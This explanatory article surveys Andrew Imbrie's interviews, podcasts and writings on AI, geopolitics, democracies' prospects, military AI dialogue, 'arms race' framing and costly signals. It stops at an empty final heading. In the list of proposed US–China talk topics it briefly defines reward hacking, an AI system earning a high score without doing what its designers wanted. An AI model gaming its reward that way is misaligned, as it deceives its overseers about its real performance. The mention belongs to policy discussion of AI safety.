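# Andrew Imbrie's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI and geopolitics

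## Who is Andrew Imbrie, and where has he spoken about AI?

Andrew Imbrie is an American foreign-policy scholar and former government adviser who teaches at Georgetown University. He wrote *The New Fire: War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI* (MIT Press, March 2022) with Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown colleague who later advised the White House on AI. Three of Imbrie's public appearances on AI have been found, and two were conversations about that book.

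There is little record of what Imbrie has said about AI. Only Bocconi University's *Humans Lead the 'AI Triad'* (2025), a question-and-answer interview, gives his views at length and in his own words. A podcast is available as audio with a short written description. The only record of the third appearance, a seminar for diplomats and congressional staff, is one sentence from the organiser.

### Career

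Imbrie grew up as the son of a US Foreign Service officer. *Dr. Andrew Imbrie*, a biographical note from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists Amman, Paris, London, Brussels, Rome and Washington as places he has lived. He told Bocconi that this upbringing left him curious about how an issue looks from different countries. His degrees are in the humanities and international relations, so he came to AI from diplomacy rather than computer science.

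Georgetown University's faculty profile, *William Imbrie*, gives the fullest account of his career. It uses "William" in the heading and "Andrew" everywhere else. He worked on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. From 2013 to 2017, he wrote speeches for Secretary of State John Kerry and served on the policy planning staff, the State Department's group for long-range strategy. He was then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, where he continued to advise Kerry. He also taught speechwriting and rhetoric at Georgetown.

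Imbrie's speechwriting helps explain his unusual attention to the words people use about AI. He next became a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre that studies what new technologies mean for national security. One of the papers that CSET lists under his name examines how often, and how, writers describe AI competition as an "arms race", using more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. Other papers on the list cover how to measure which country leads in AI, how far China and Russia cooperate on it, and, in *Decoding Intentions*, how governments can make their intentions about it believable. In another piece he argued that a government's success in adopting new technology depends on bureaucratic politics, a view that his four years in a foreign ministry may have shaped.

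While at CSET, he advised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 to recommend policy on AI and defence. He then went back into government as a senior adviser on cyber and emerging technology to the US ambassador and deputy ambassador at the United Nations. By March 2023 he had returned to Georgetown as an associate professor of the practice, a title for teachers who come from professional life. He holds the Gracias Chair in Security and Emerging Technology there and remains an affiliate of CSET.

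### *The New Fire*

*The New Fire* (Buchanan and Imbrie, 2022) compares AI to fire, which is useful under control and destructive out of it. The first of the book's three parts, "Ignition", has a chapter on each of AI's three "sparks" (data, algorithms and computing power) and a fourth on the ways AI fails. The second, "Fuel", covers uses of AI in chapters titled "Inventing", "Killing", "Hacking" and "Lying". The last, "Wildfire", has two chapters, "Fear" and "Hope". Throughout, Buchanan and Imbrie sort attitudes to AI into those of evangelists (who stress its benefits), warriors (who want it for national security) and Cassandras (who warn of its limits and dangers). They argue that AI need not favour autocracies over democracies. Ringquist (2024), an instructor at the US Army's staff college who reviewed the book for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, described it as part history,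 part technology primer and part policy treatise. He thought the material on hacking and deception might be the most useful part.

The three sparks are more technically known as the AI triad, a name from Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a CSET paper of August 2020. Buchanan sums up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Data are the examples from which a system learns, an algorithm is the procedure by which it learns from them, and computing power is the hardware that runs the procedure. Buchanan contrasts machine learning with expert systems, the older approach, in which programmers wrote human knowledge into the machine directly. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and relied heavily on advice from grandmasters.

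To show how the inputs work together, Buchanan used GPT-3 as an example, a language model OpenAI had released that year. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and had it predict the next word in a sentence. They ran it for days on powerful computers until its predictions improved. GPT-3 could then continue a news report or write the next stanza of a poem in a given poet's style.

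Computer scientists had long used the three-way division, and Buchanan did not claim to have invented it. He wanted a version that policymakers could remember, because he thought officials who did not understand AI would be slow to see its uses and would also miss its flaws. Imbrie has kept the triad in his own explanations, and in the Bocconi interview he added that people design and direct all three parts.

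He also calls AI a general-purpose technology. Economists use the term for an invention, such as electricity, that spreads into many industries and changes how each of them works. Writers on security also use it to include effects on military power, since electricity changed ships and communications as well as factories. Imbrie uses the term to make a point about diplomacy, that no single country can capture all the benefits of such a technology or shut out all its risks.

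The book's dates matter for interpreting conversations about it. MIT Press published the hardback and e-book on 8 March 2022 and the paperback on 5 March 2024. According to an author note with the book, Buchanan and Imbrie had both taken leave from Georgetown to work for the government, Buchanan at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Imbrie at the State Department. (Imbrie's post was presumably the one at the United Nations, since the US mission there is part of the State Department.) According to the note, they had finished the book before entering government, and the views in it were theirs alone.

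The Italian translation, *Il nuovo fuoco*, followed in 2024, with a preface by Alessandro Aresu, an Italian analyst of geopolitics. The preface, *Gli Stati Uniti e la geopolitica nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Aresu, 2024), dates the start of Buchanan's White House work to June 2021. If that is right, the manuscript was complete by about the middle of 2021, well over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Aresu points out that the passages on computer chips are now dated. A reader might conclude from them that Google's spending had ended the chipmaker NVIDIA's lead in AI hardware, but by 2024 that lead was stronger than before.

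Aresu also recommends the book to Italian readers as a guide to the thinking behind recent US policy, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. That seems fair for Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023, but less obviously so for Imbrie. Aresu describes Buchanan's government posts in detail but none of Imbrie's.

### Public appearances

Imbrie's earliest traceable talks from his time at CSET were about *Power on the Precipice*, his book on the choices facing US foreign policy. Yale University Press published it on 8 September 2020, and he launched it that morning in an online event with Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser who became director of national intelligence four months later. CSET's short report of the launch, also titled *Power on the Precipice*, includes some quotations. It describes him discussing how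 to judge a country's power and does not mention AI.

Three more online events on the same book featured similar speakers. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The Path Forward* (2020), held the day after the launch, listed William J. Burns, a career diplomat and then Carnegie's president, along with the foreign-policy scholars Mira Rapp-Hooper and Ashley J. Tellis. IBEI's *Power on the Precipice* (2020), a webinar from an international-relations institute in Barcelona, paired Imbrie with the ambassador Frans van Daele. Thought Gallery's *P&P Live!: Andrew Imbrie*, a listing on an events site, advertised a conversation with Richard Stengel, a former State Department official, for the Washington bookshop Politics and Prose. None of the announcements mentions AI. They are useful mainly for showing that Imbrie was used to addressing diplomats, officials and people who follow foreign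 policy.

There is no trace of a similar run of events in the spring of 2022, when *The New Fire* came out, although one would be expected for a new book. An obvious explanation is that both authors were in government at the time, and serving officials are seldom free to tour with a book about policy. This is an inference, as neither author has given that reason, and they may have given talks that left no record.

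Imbrie recorded the first known conversation about the book on 2 December 2022, for an episode of Diplomatic Immunity (2023), a podcast from Georgetown's Institute for the Study of Diplomacy. Aresu cites an article on biotechnology that Imbrie and three co-authors had published twelve days earlier in *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security, which suggests that Imbrie was speaking for himself again by then. The producers describe the episode as an introduction to what AI is, what people use it for and why it matters to national security. They also promise references to *The Terminator* and to Matthew Broderick, presumably because Broderick starred in *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer almost starts a nuclear war.

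The episode was recorded two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT but did not come out until 29 March 2023, by which time chatbots were everywhere in the news. A listener who went by the release date could easily mistake it for Imbrie's response to that news.

On 1 March 2024, Imbrie taught a session in Washington called "Understanding A.I. Essentials". It was the first in a four-part series organised by Meridian International Center, a non-profit that works on diplomacy, for 32 mid-career people from the State Department, Congress and technology firms. According to Meridian's *Meridian Convenes American Diplomats, Congressional Staffers, and Tech Industry Leaders* (2024), he "shared insights and dispelled myths about large language models", the type of system behind ChatGPT, though the account doesn't specify which myths. Other speakers led the later sessions on geopolitics, America's competitors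 and global rules for AI, so the organisers seem to have wanted Imbrie to explain the technology plainly, which is close to what Buchanan had designed the triad for.

The Bocconi interview is the latest of the three and by far the most informative. The text is undated, but Bocconi University's list of news stories gives the date as 30 January 2025. Bocconi had a stake in the book because its press had published the Italian edition. The interviewer asked six questions, most of which invited Imbrie to explain an idea from the book, and none challenged its argument. The interview is therefore good evidence of what Imbrie thinks, but it gives little indication of how he would answer a critic.

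The known appearances, in order of date, are as follows.

| Date | Host | Format | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2020 | CSET | Online book launch with Avril Haines | *Power on the Precipice* | Summary with short quotations; CSET also promised a video |
| 9 September 2020 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Online discussion | *Power on the Precipice* | Announcement |
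| 19 October 2020 | IBEI | Webinar with Frans van Daele | *Power on the Precipice* | Announcement; video, according to IBEI |
| Date unknown | Politics and Prose | Online talk with Richard Stengel | *Power on the Precipice* | Announcement |
| 2 December 2022 (release 29 March 2023) | Diplomatic Immunity | Podcast | *The New Fire*; AI and national security | Audio and a short description |
| 1 March 2024 | Meridian International Center | Seminar | Basics of AI; large language models | One-sentence summary |
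| 30 January 2025 | Bocconi University | Interview | *The New Fire*; AI and democracy | Full text |

Lawfare has a contributor biography for Andrew Imbrie, but no Lawfare podcast episode with him as a guest has turned up. Other podcasts or panels may also be missing from this report, especially any that billed him as William Imbrie.

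## What does he say about AI competition and the role of democracies?

Imbrie's recorded remarks on competition between states begin with power in general. At the September 2020 launch of *Power on the Precipice*, where he appeared with Avril Haines, someone asked him how to weigh American power in a turbulent world. According to a summary by CSET, which hosted the event, he compared power to the weather, saying that everyone is familiar with it but no one can assess it on a single dimension. He said the United States might be a global power and still be less well placed in the South China Sea.

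He recommended looking at at least four things about a country: trends rather than snapshots; its institutions, which he called "the way we convert power into influence"; intangibles such as political and social cohesion, organisational culture and national morale; and the situation in which it wants to use its power. He also said that great powers always argue over how to divide spending between civilian and military needs, because their resources are limited and their aspirations may not be.

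The advice also applies well to the question of which country leads in AI. A ranking of countries by their best model is a snapshot. A country may also have excellent models but ministries that cannot use them, and so fail to convert the power it has. Imbrie (2024) made a similar point about AI in *Five Key Issues to Watch in AI in 2025*, an essay for Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. He wrote that new versions of the big models would get the headlines, but that the speed, scale and depth of adoption might matter more for a nation's long-term growth and competitiveness.

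### Fire and the AI triad

In a January 2025 interview with Bocconi University, Imbrie explained the title of *The New Fire*. He called metaphors "imperfect devices" but thought fire a good guide to AI's near- and medium-term future. People can use fire as a weapon, and they can also lose control of it. The benefits and risks are hard to separate, so he wanted foresight, civic engagement and close partnerships between governments, industry and universities.

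Imbrie cares about the choice of metaphor because "the way we think and speak about AI matters." An "arms race", the phrase he studied at CSET, implies a winner and a loser. Fire is a better fit for drug discovery, or for an accident that hurts everyone. The fire metaphor is weaker on responsibility, since fire occurs in nature and companies build AI on purpose. Imbrie made up for this in the interview by pointing to the people behind the AI triad. He said policymakers, legislators, executives and citizens are responsible for managing the risks.

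In the same answer, he said that by some measures the three inputs had been growing exponentially, but that people were debating whether the largest models now faced diminishing returns from data and computing power. He did not take a side in that debate. In the essay, published seven weeks earlier, he had written that there was "some evidence" of leading models falling short of scaling laws, the observed tendency of larger networks to perform better when developers train them with more data and computing power. He added that many of these estimates applied only to large language models, and that some people expected the next gains to come from giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer.

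Nearly two years later, progress has continued, and much of it has come from better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more out of each unit of computing power, had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

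Part of the gain comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward good answers. Imbrie's essay had cited an early case of this, o1, which OpenAI trained to reason through intermediate steps.

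Pretraining has not stalled either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, and Radar Digital reports that indicators of capability did not speed up to the same extent.

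Better data has helped too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used about ten million times less computation than a run of 10^26 operations, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. The result fits Imbrie's view that the quality of data matters as much as the quantity.

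No comment by Imbrie on these findings has turned up. They support his emphasis on people, since researchers develop the better methods and produce the cleaner data. They also suggest that a country can't rely on a lead in chips alone.

### Evangelists, warriors and Cassandras

Imbrie told Bocconi that the book's three camps are all "legitimate and help to enrich the debate". The evangelists' hopes include better medical diagnosis, the warriors expect today's innovations to appear soon on the battlefield, and the Cassandras fear the mix of uncertainty and exuberance in which people take dangerous decisions. (In the Greek myth Cassandra's warnings were true and nobody believed her, so the label is kinder to the pessimists than it sounds.)

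He sees the camps as overlapping. Someone can believe in AI for science and still see the risks, or care most about national security and still want funding for testing. Voorhees describes the camps more starkly in *BOOK REVIEW*, his review of *The New Fire* for the security news site The Cipher Brief. He writes that evangelists see no downside to AI if people manage it well, and Cassandras predict disaster. Imbrie's softer version is easier to accept, but it is less useful when the camps want incompatible things, such as pausing development and speeding it up. Imbrie said that societies must strike a balance between the camps but did not say where.

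### The case for democracies

The Bocconi interviewer asked about AI's potential to transform democracy and to strengthen autocracy. Imbrie first warned that badly managed AI could deepen divisions, disrupt labour markets and spread falsehoods, damaging the trust on which self-government depends. He acknowledged the fear that it would help authoritarian governments centralise control at home and press their advantage abroad. He also agreed that democracies are "under stress", but thought it a mistake to underestimate them.

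The first is that democratic governments answer to their citizens and can therefore correct their mistakes. In Carnegie Council's *The Confidence Trap* (2013), a talk on his book of that name, the political theorist David Runciman traced this idea to Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that democracies make more mistakes than other governments and also correct more. The trap is that people who expect their democracy to recover may grow complacent. Speed is also a problem with AI, because models change by the month while elections come every few years.

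Imbrie next argues that democracies hear a greater variety of voices when they make policy. He counts transparency and broad participation as strengths. They can also slow a government down. Voorhees, summarising the book, notes that technology companies resisted working on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, whereas the Chinese Communist Party can compel any company to work with the state. Imbrie did not discuss this trade-off in the interview, but one could reply on his behalf that companies that can refuse a project can also say it is a bad idea.

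The last step concerns partnerships, which he said democracies can form in ways that are "more enduring and less transactional" than authoritarian governments have often managed. Quarrels among allies don't refute this, because it is a comparison, but there have been many. In *Agile Alliances*, a CSET report, Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020) had already warned that America's alliances were weakening. In *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Scott and Pan (2026) describe a moment when "decades-old norms and alliances are fraying". Imbrie's claim looks safer as a statement about what democracies can do than as a forecast.

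Reviewers have generally liked the book in which Buchanan and Imbrie make this case at length. Booksellers' pages quote Andrew Robinson, who called it "authoritative" in the science journal *Nature*. Voorhees thought it even-handed and a useful corrective to alarmist writing about AI and China. He would have put more emphasis on the obstacles facing Xi Jinping, which he thinks could easily stop China from becoming the innovator Xi wants. He was less impressed by the book's advice, writing that some of its proposals on American education and immigration had been tried before and others were "simply not practical politically".

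Ringquist's review of Buchanan and Imbrie is also favourable. He thought the early chapters explained the technology and its history well, and that the book could teach military leaders how to organise defences against deepfakes and automated attacks. His criticism is mild. He writes that Buchanan and Imbrie "assume" autocracies will have fewer qualms than democracies about machines that kill. He also thinks any government could slide into abusing AI, and imagines a security crisis that leads by small steps to automated crowd control. If he is right, accountability has to work during an emergency, when it is usually weakest.

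### Remedies, and the 2026 elections

When the interviewer asked how democracies could avoid falling behind, Imbrie mostly listed what they were already doing. They were funding basic and applied research, supporting semiconductor manufacturing, widening access to shared data and computing power, and working on norms for responsible use. They were also investing together in safety training, incident reporting (to learn from each other's failures), and test and evaluation (checking before and during use that a system works as intended and fails safely). He said there was "no silver bullet" and that countries should fit solutions to local conditions and then share them.

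He named several remedies for deceptive media, including content authenticity tools, which record where an image or video came from, and digital watermarking, which puts a detectable mark in AI-generated material. He also mentioned deepfake detection and, over the longer term, media literacy and civic renewal.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a hard test for this part of his programme. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them carried no disclosure. The group had detected less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 campaigns. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later,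 higher total.

Some uses were harmless, such as replacing stock footage of a handshake, but others were not. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue that Talarico never gave.

Labels would help, because people are bad at spotting synthetic images. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, US adults correctly identify images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with about 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney. But people could find out who was behind the Paxton ad without a detector. In many cases there was no duty to disclose, which Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame on a patchwork of state laws. The tools on Imbrie's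 list work only if campaigns and platforms use them, and he did not say in the interview whether the law should require them to.

Labeling AI-generated ads may not be enough. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims can influence voters even when they know an ad is AI-generated, and that other voters may stop believing anything. This is close to the loss of trust that Imbrie described. It is also a fair test of his first step, self-correction. Talarico said he had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation, so correction had started, but it was well behind the ads. There is no record of Imbrie's views on the 2026 campaigns.

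### Working with allies and with rivals

Imbrie spoke about partnerships only in general terms at Bocconi. *Agile Alliances*, which he wrote with four co-authors in 2020, is more specific. It proposes ten initiatives in three groups: defend against digital authoritarianism, network with like-minded countries, and project influence abroad. He and his co-authors chose partners for each by comparing what countries could contribute in data, algorithms, talent and computing power, and how well their interests and values fitted those of the United States. Several initiatives match remedies from the interview, but none is about labelling synthetic media.

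| Remedy in the Bocconi interview | Proposal in *Agile Alliances* | Suggested partners |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | A joint research challenge, on subjects such as verifying complex control systems | Japan, Germany, South Korea, France, UK, Netherlands |
| Chip manufacturing | Shared export controls that keep China dependent on imported AI chips | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore, Netherlands |
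| Shared data | Pooled non-sensitive government data, such as weather and disease records | UK, Germany, Japan, France, Netherlands, New Zealand |
| Norms, test and evaluation | International rules and testing standards, with certificates for companies that support privacy and democratic values | Canada, UK, Ireland, Australia, Singapore, Japan |

The interview and the report differ in tone on chips. In the interview, Imbrie talked about helping democracies make chips, while the report also recommends stopping China from making its own.

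Imbrie and colleagues acknowledged that although allies add to American capability, working with them creates inefficiencies and requires compromise. They also noted that countries can use a shared network against others that depend on it. Their example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States used it to strengthen sanctions on Iran, and China began exploring alternatives. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, adds that AI may intensify the usual difficulties of multinational military operations, and recommends common agreements and standards. CSET's *An Alliance-Centered Approach to AI* accepts that alliances have drawbacks but argues that the real risk is letting them become "a wasting asset".

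Imbrie wants cooperation to extend beyond allies. He told Bocconi that even as nations compete over AI, they can work together to promote stability, widen access to opportunity and solve problems such as climate change, food security and nuclear proliferation. He called for "a complex geometry of diplomacy", with some talks between two countries, some in small groups and some in forums open to all. He did not explain how a government should ask a country for help on one problem while trying to restrict its chip supply. He comes closer to an answer in his written work on talks between rival militaries and on costly signals.

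### Five issues for 2025

In the December 2024 essay, Imbrie argues less for democracies than he does in the interview and focuses more on open questions, of which he lists five.

1. Is data really the "new oil"? He thought the phrase too simple, since raw data takes a lot of work to make usable and can carry bias. He advised readers to watch the court cases over training on copyrighted material, and attempts to do more with small or synthetic datasets.
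2. Where will the next breakthroughs come from? His tentative bet was on what one of his students called "system-to-model innovation", in which developers first add an improvement around a model and then train it into the model itself, as OpenAI did with o1.
3. Will scaling laws continue to hold, and if so, for how long, at what cost and for whose benefit? Here he was concerned with energy as well as performance. New data centres would strain the electricity grid, and it was unclear whether AI would speed up or disrupt the move to clean energy.
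4. Should we "pump the brakes, press on the gas, or apply shock absorbers"? Braking means a pause or a slower pace. Those who favour the gas fear that heavy regulation would hand the advantage to authoritarian competitors. Shock absorbers are measures such as audits, incident tracking and liability for harm, which let development continue. He described this third approach as "gathering steam" and seems to favour it, though he never quite says so.
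5. Is the right goal AI for democracy, or to democratise AI? The first means helping coalitions of democracies to lead. The second means making models, tools and infrastructure widely available while monitoring the risks. He thought the two could be compatible.

The fifth question raises the most serious objection to his case, that the line between democracies and autocracies is in the wrong place. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that AI amplifies the power of whoever uses it. According to Plutopia News Network's *Bruce Schneier*, the summary of a podcast about his book *Rewiring Democracy*, he thinks democrats can use it to strengthen participation, and authoritarians or monopolistic technology companies can use it to strengthen surveillance. Some of those companies are American. Ringquist observes that countries outside the two camps can learn from American or Chinese uses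 of AI, and that many have not chosen the American model. Even *Agile Alliances*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "a democratic way of AI", recommends Singapore as a partner on both chips and norms, although one party has governed Singapore since 1959.

Imbrie's best reply is in the essay, where he asked readers to take seriously a third perspective, that of the "global majority". For many countries, he wrote, the key question "isn't whether democracies win or authoritarian competitors gain the upper hand". They want access to AI that meets their needs in areas such as education, health care and food security, and more say in how the world governs it. He thought much of the story of 2025 might take place in capitals far from Washington and Beijing.

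This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. If most governments aren't choosing a side, democracies will have to win them over with something useful. *Agile Alliances* proposes one such offer, a network to help developing countries get secure digital infrastructure and high-performance computing while protecting their citizens' data. The reply doesn't address abuses of power inside democracies. The closest he comes to answering that is his remark to Bocconi that whether AI can work for democracy is "a proposition that citizens must prove together".

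## What does he say about military AI and the risk that rivals misread each other?

Hardly any of Imbrie's spoken remarks on military AI are available as text. In the Bocconi interview he mentioned the battlefield and nuclear proliferation only in passing. The Diplomatic Immunity episode probably contains more, since its producers list "Will machines rise up and destroy us all?!" among the questions he discussed. No transcript has turned up, so his answer is unknown. His written work, nearly all of it co-authored, is a much better guide to his views.

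### Maven and the Dead Hand

The contents page of *Il nuovo fuoco*, Egea's Italian edition of *The New Fire*, shows which stories he and Buchanan could draw on when they talked about the book. The chapter "Inventing" has a section on Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, a job analysts had been doing by eye. Google employees protested against their company's part in it, and in 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. The next two sections are about dissent and about inventing AI in an autocracy.

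The chapter "Killing" begins with algorithmic warfare and moves to a section called "The Only Winning Move". The phrase comes from the end of *WarGames*, when the military computer concludes that the way to win a nuclear war is not to play. The podcast's Matthew Broderick reference may well have come from there.

Maven has grown much larger since then. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August 2026) concludes that most military AI still consists of narrow tools that help people process data. These tools made the airstrikes in Iran faster and more numerous but did not bring strategic success.

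"Fear", the chapter on how things could go wrong between states, opens with the Dead Hand, a Soviet system from the 1980s. By most accounts, commanders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker. This guaranteed retaliation, and arguably made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait when a warning was unclear. But Moscow kept the system secret, and a deterrent works only on people who know about it. The next section is about diplomacy, which Imbrie had written about before.

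### Why rival militaries should talk

In January 2020 Imbrie and Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, published *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* in *Defense One*, an American news site on defence. They begin with Poseidon, a nuclear-armed Russian underwater drone that can navigate by itself. According to press reports of a US intelligence assessment, Russia aimed to field it by 2027. Imbrie and Kania ask readers to imagine one getting lost and entering another country's waters. That country would have to decide, probably quickly, whether the drone had been sent to attack, even though nobody had ordered one.

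Imbrie and Kania argue for talks because militaries tend to assume the worst of each other, so an accident can look deliberate. Militaries may also rush untested systems into service for fear of falling behind. In the longer policy brief behind the article, the two add that opposing AI systems could interact in ways nobody predicted, and that an enemy could corrupt a system's data or exploit quirks in its algorithms. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's systems to work properly.

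The steps they propose start with the easiest.

1. Agree on definitions of the main terms.
2. Review existing safety research together, and cooperate on narrow topics such as standards for checking autonomous vehicles.
3. Hold talks between unofficial experts ("Track 2", in diplomatic jargon) or a mix of officials and experts ("Track 1.5") on concrete technical problems. One example is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.
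4. Bring AI safety into existing official dialogues on nuclear weapons and cyber security, and eventually discuss testing methods in military-to-military talks.
5. If all this goes well, share some research that makes accidents less likely, such as work on failsafe mechanisms.

The last step has a precedent. During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and offered to share the technology.

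The obvious problem with cooperation is that safer weapons are also better weapons, and Imbrie and Kania concede that it could help a rival field reliable AI sooner. How much this matters depends on whether the rival would otherwise deploy unreliable systems, in which case helping it prevents accidents with little downside, or wait until they were reliable, in which case helping it brings them forward. Imbrie and Kania left how much different countries care about reliability to later research, so their argument is incomplete at an important point.

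They also attached conditions, saying that American participants should guard against spying, insist on reciprocity, and speak openly about China's use of facial recognition against Uighurs. Imbrie and Kania noticed that no single office in the US government seemed to keep track of such dialogues, so officials might not know what American experts were learning.

Something like their first step has since happened, although nothing shows that their article prompted it. In an event transcript, Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, describes unofficial US–China talks on AI and national security that had continued under two US presidents. The participants realised early on that they lacked shared definitions, so in August 2024 each side produced its own glossary. The American one is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Parallel glossaries help each side understand what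 the other means by a word, but that falls short of agreeing on a meaning. At the official level, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither government offered a way to check this.

### Counting "arms race" language

Imbrie and Kania thought that talk of an "AI arms race" could itself make matters worse. According to CSET's *Mainframes*, governments that believe they are in a race may neglect safety and cooperate less. For that study, Imbrie and his colleagues searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for any description of AI as a contest. They included comparisons with the Cold War and phrases like "battle for talent" as well as "arms race". They then classified each use by whether it was meant to push for change, explain the state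 of the world, or criticise the idea of a race.

The number of articles with this language rose, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used it to explain. In the United States, the people most often associated with using it to push for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they came mainly from the French and Russian governments.

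In a much broader follow-up, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared the language of competition with three other ways of writing about AI.

| Way of describing AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 0.5% |
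| Economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four, but more than 95% of the articles used none of them. Imbrie and colleagues took this to mean policymakers still had room to shape the debate. They were less comfortable with the general press, which seemed to be converging on competition while specialist outlets had become more varied.

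The figures probably overstate how much of this was about war. The search counted a use when "AI" appeared within about 20 characters of a word such as "battle", "rivalry" or "competition", so it would also catch companies competing for customers. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, accounts for 380 of the 1,702 uses, more than a fifth. A word count also can't show whether any official who read about an arms race then cut a safety budget.

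### Costly signals

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET report by Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, is about how rivals who talk to each other decide what to believe. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will hurt the sender politically, financially or in reputation if it backs down or fails to deliver.

A rival has good reason to believe a government's promise if the government would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. If the government would lose nothing, the promise is cheap talk. Money spent in advance is gone whether or not the government later breaks its word, so it is informative only if a government that didn't mean what it said would have been unwilling to spend it.

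Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four ways a signal can be costly. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) trace this scheme to the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking its word | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing rules, large investments in test facilities |
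| Instalment costs | Later, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset them later | Models whose workings are easier to interpret, alternative designs |

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the scheme to military AI, to the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and to companies that release language models. The best-known example is Anthropic, which held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a product of similar ability. Anthropic gave up revenue that it could not expect to recover, which they classed as an instalment cost. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they wrote that the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's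 release seemed to spur. They found the "system card" that OpenAI published on the risks of its GPT-4 model a less successful signal.

This example is clear but not conclusive. Outsiders could not see how much revenue Anthropic had given up, and a company whose chatbot wasn't ready would have behaved much the same way. The restraint also ended once a competitor moved, which is when a rival government would most want it to last.

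Imbrie, Daniels and Toner say that signalling in general has limits. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but many more people now send messages that a foreign government might take seriously. Some of them don't mean to send a signal, and companies may count costs differently from governments. Signals sent together can reinforce or contradict each other. Openness makes a signal easier to believe but may conflict with privacy and security. A signal can also harm the sender more than intended. For example, when the United States promotes democratic AI, it risks alienating partners who don't share those values and being accused of hypocrisy by others.

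### The OpenAI board dispute

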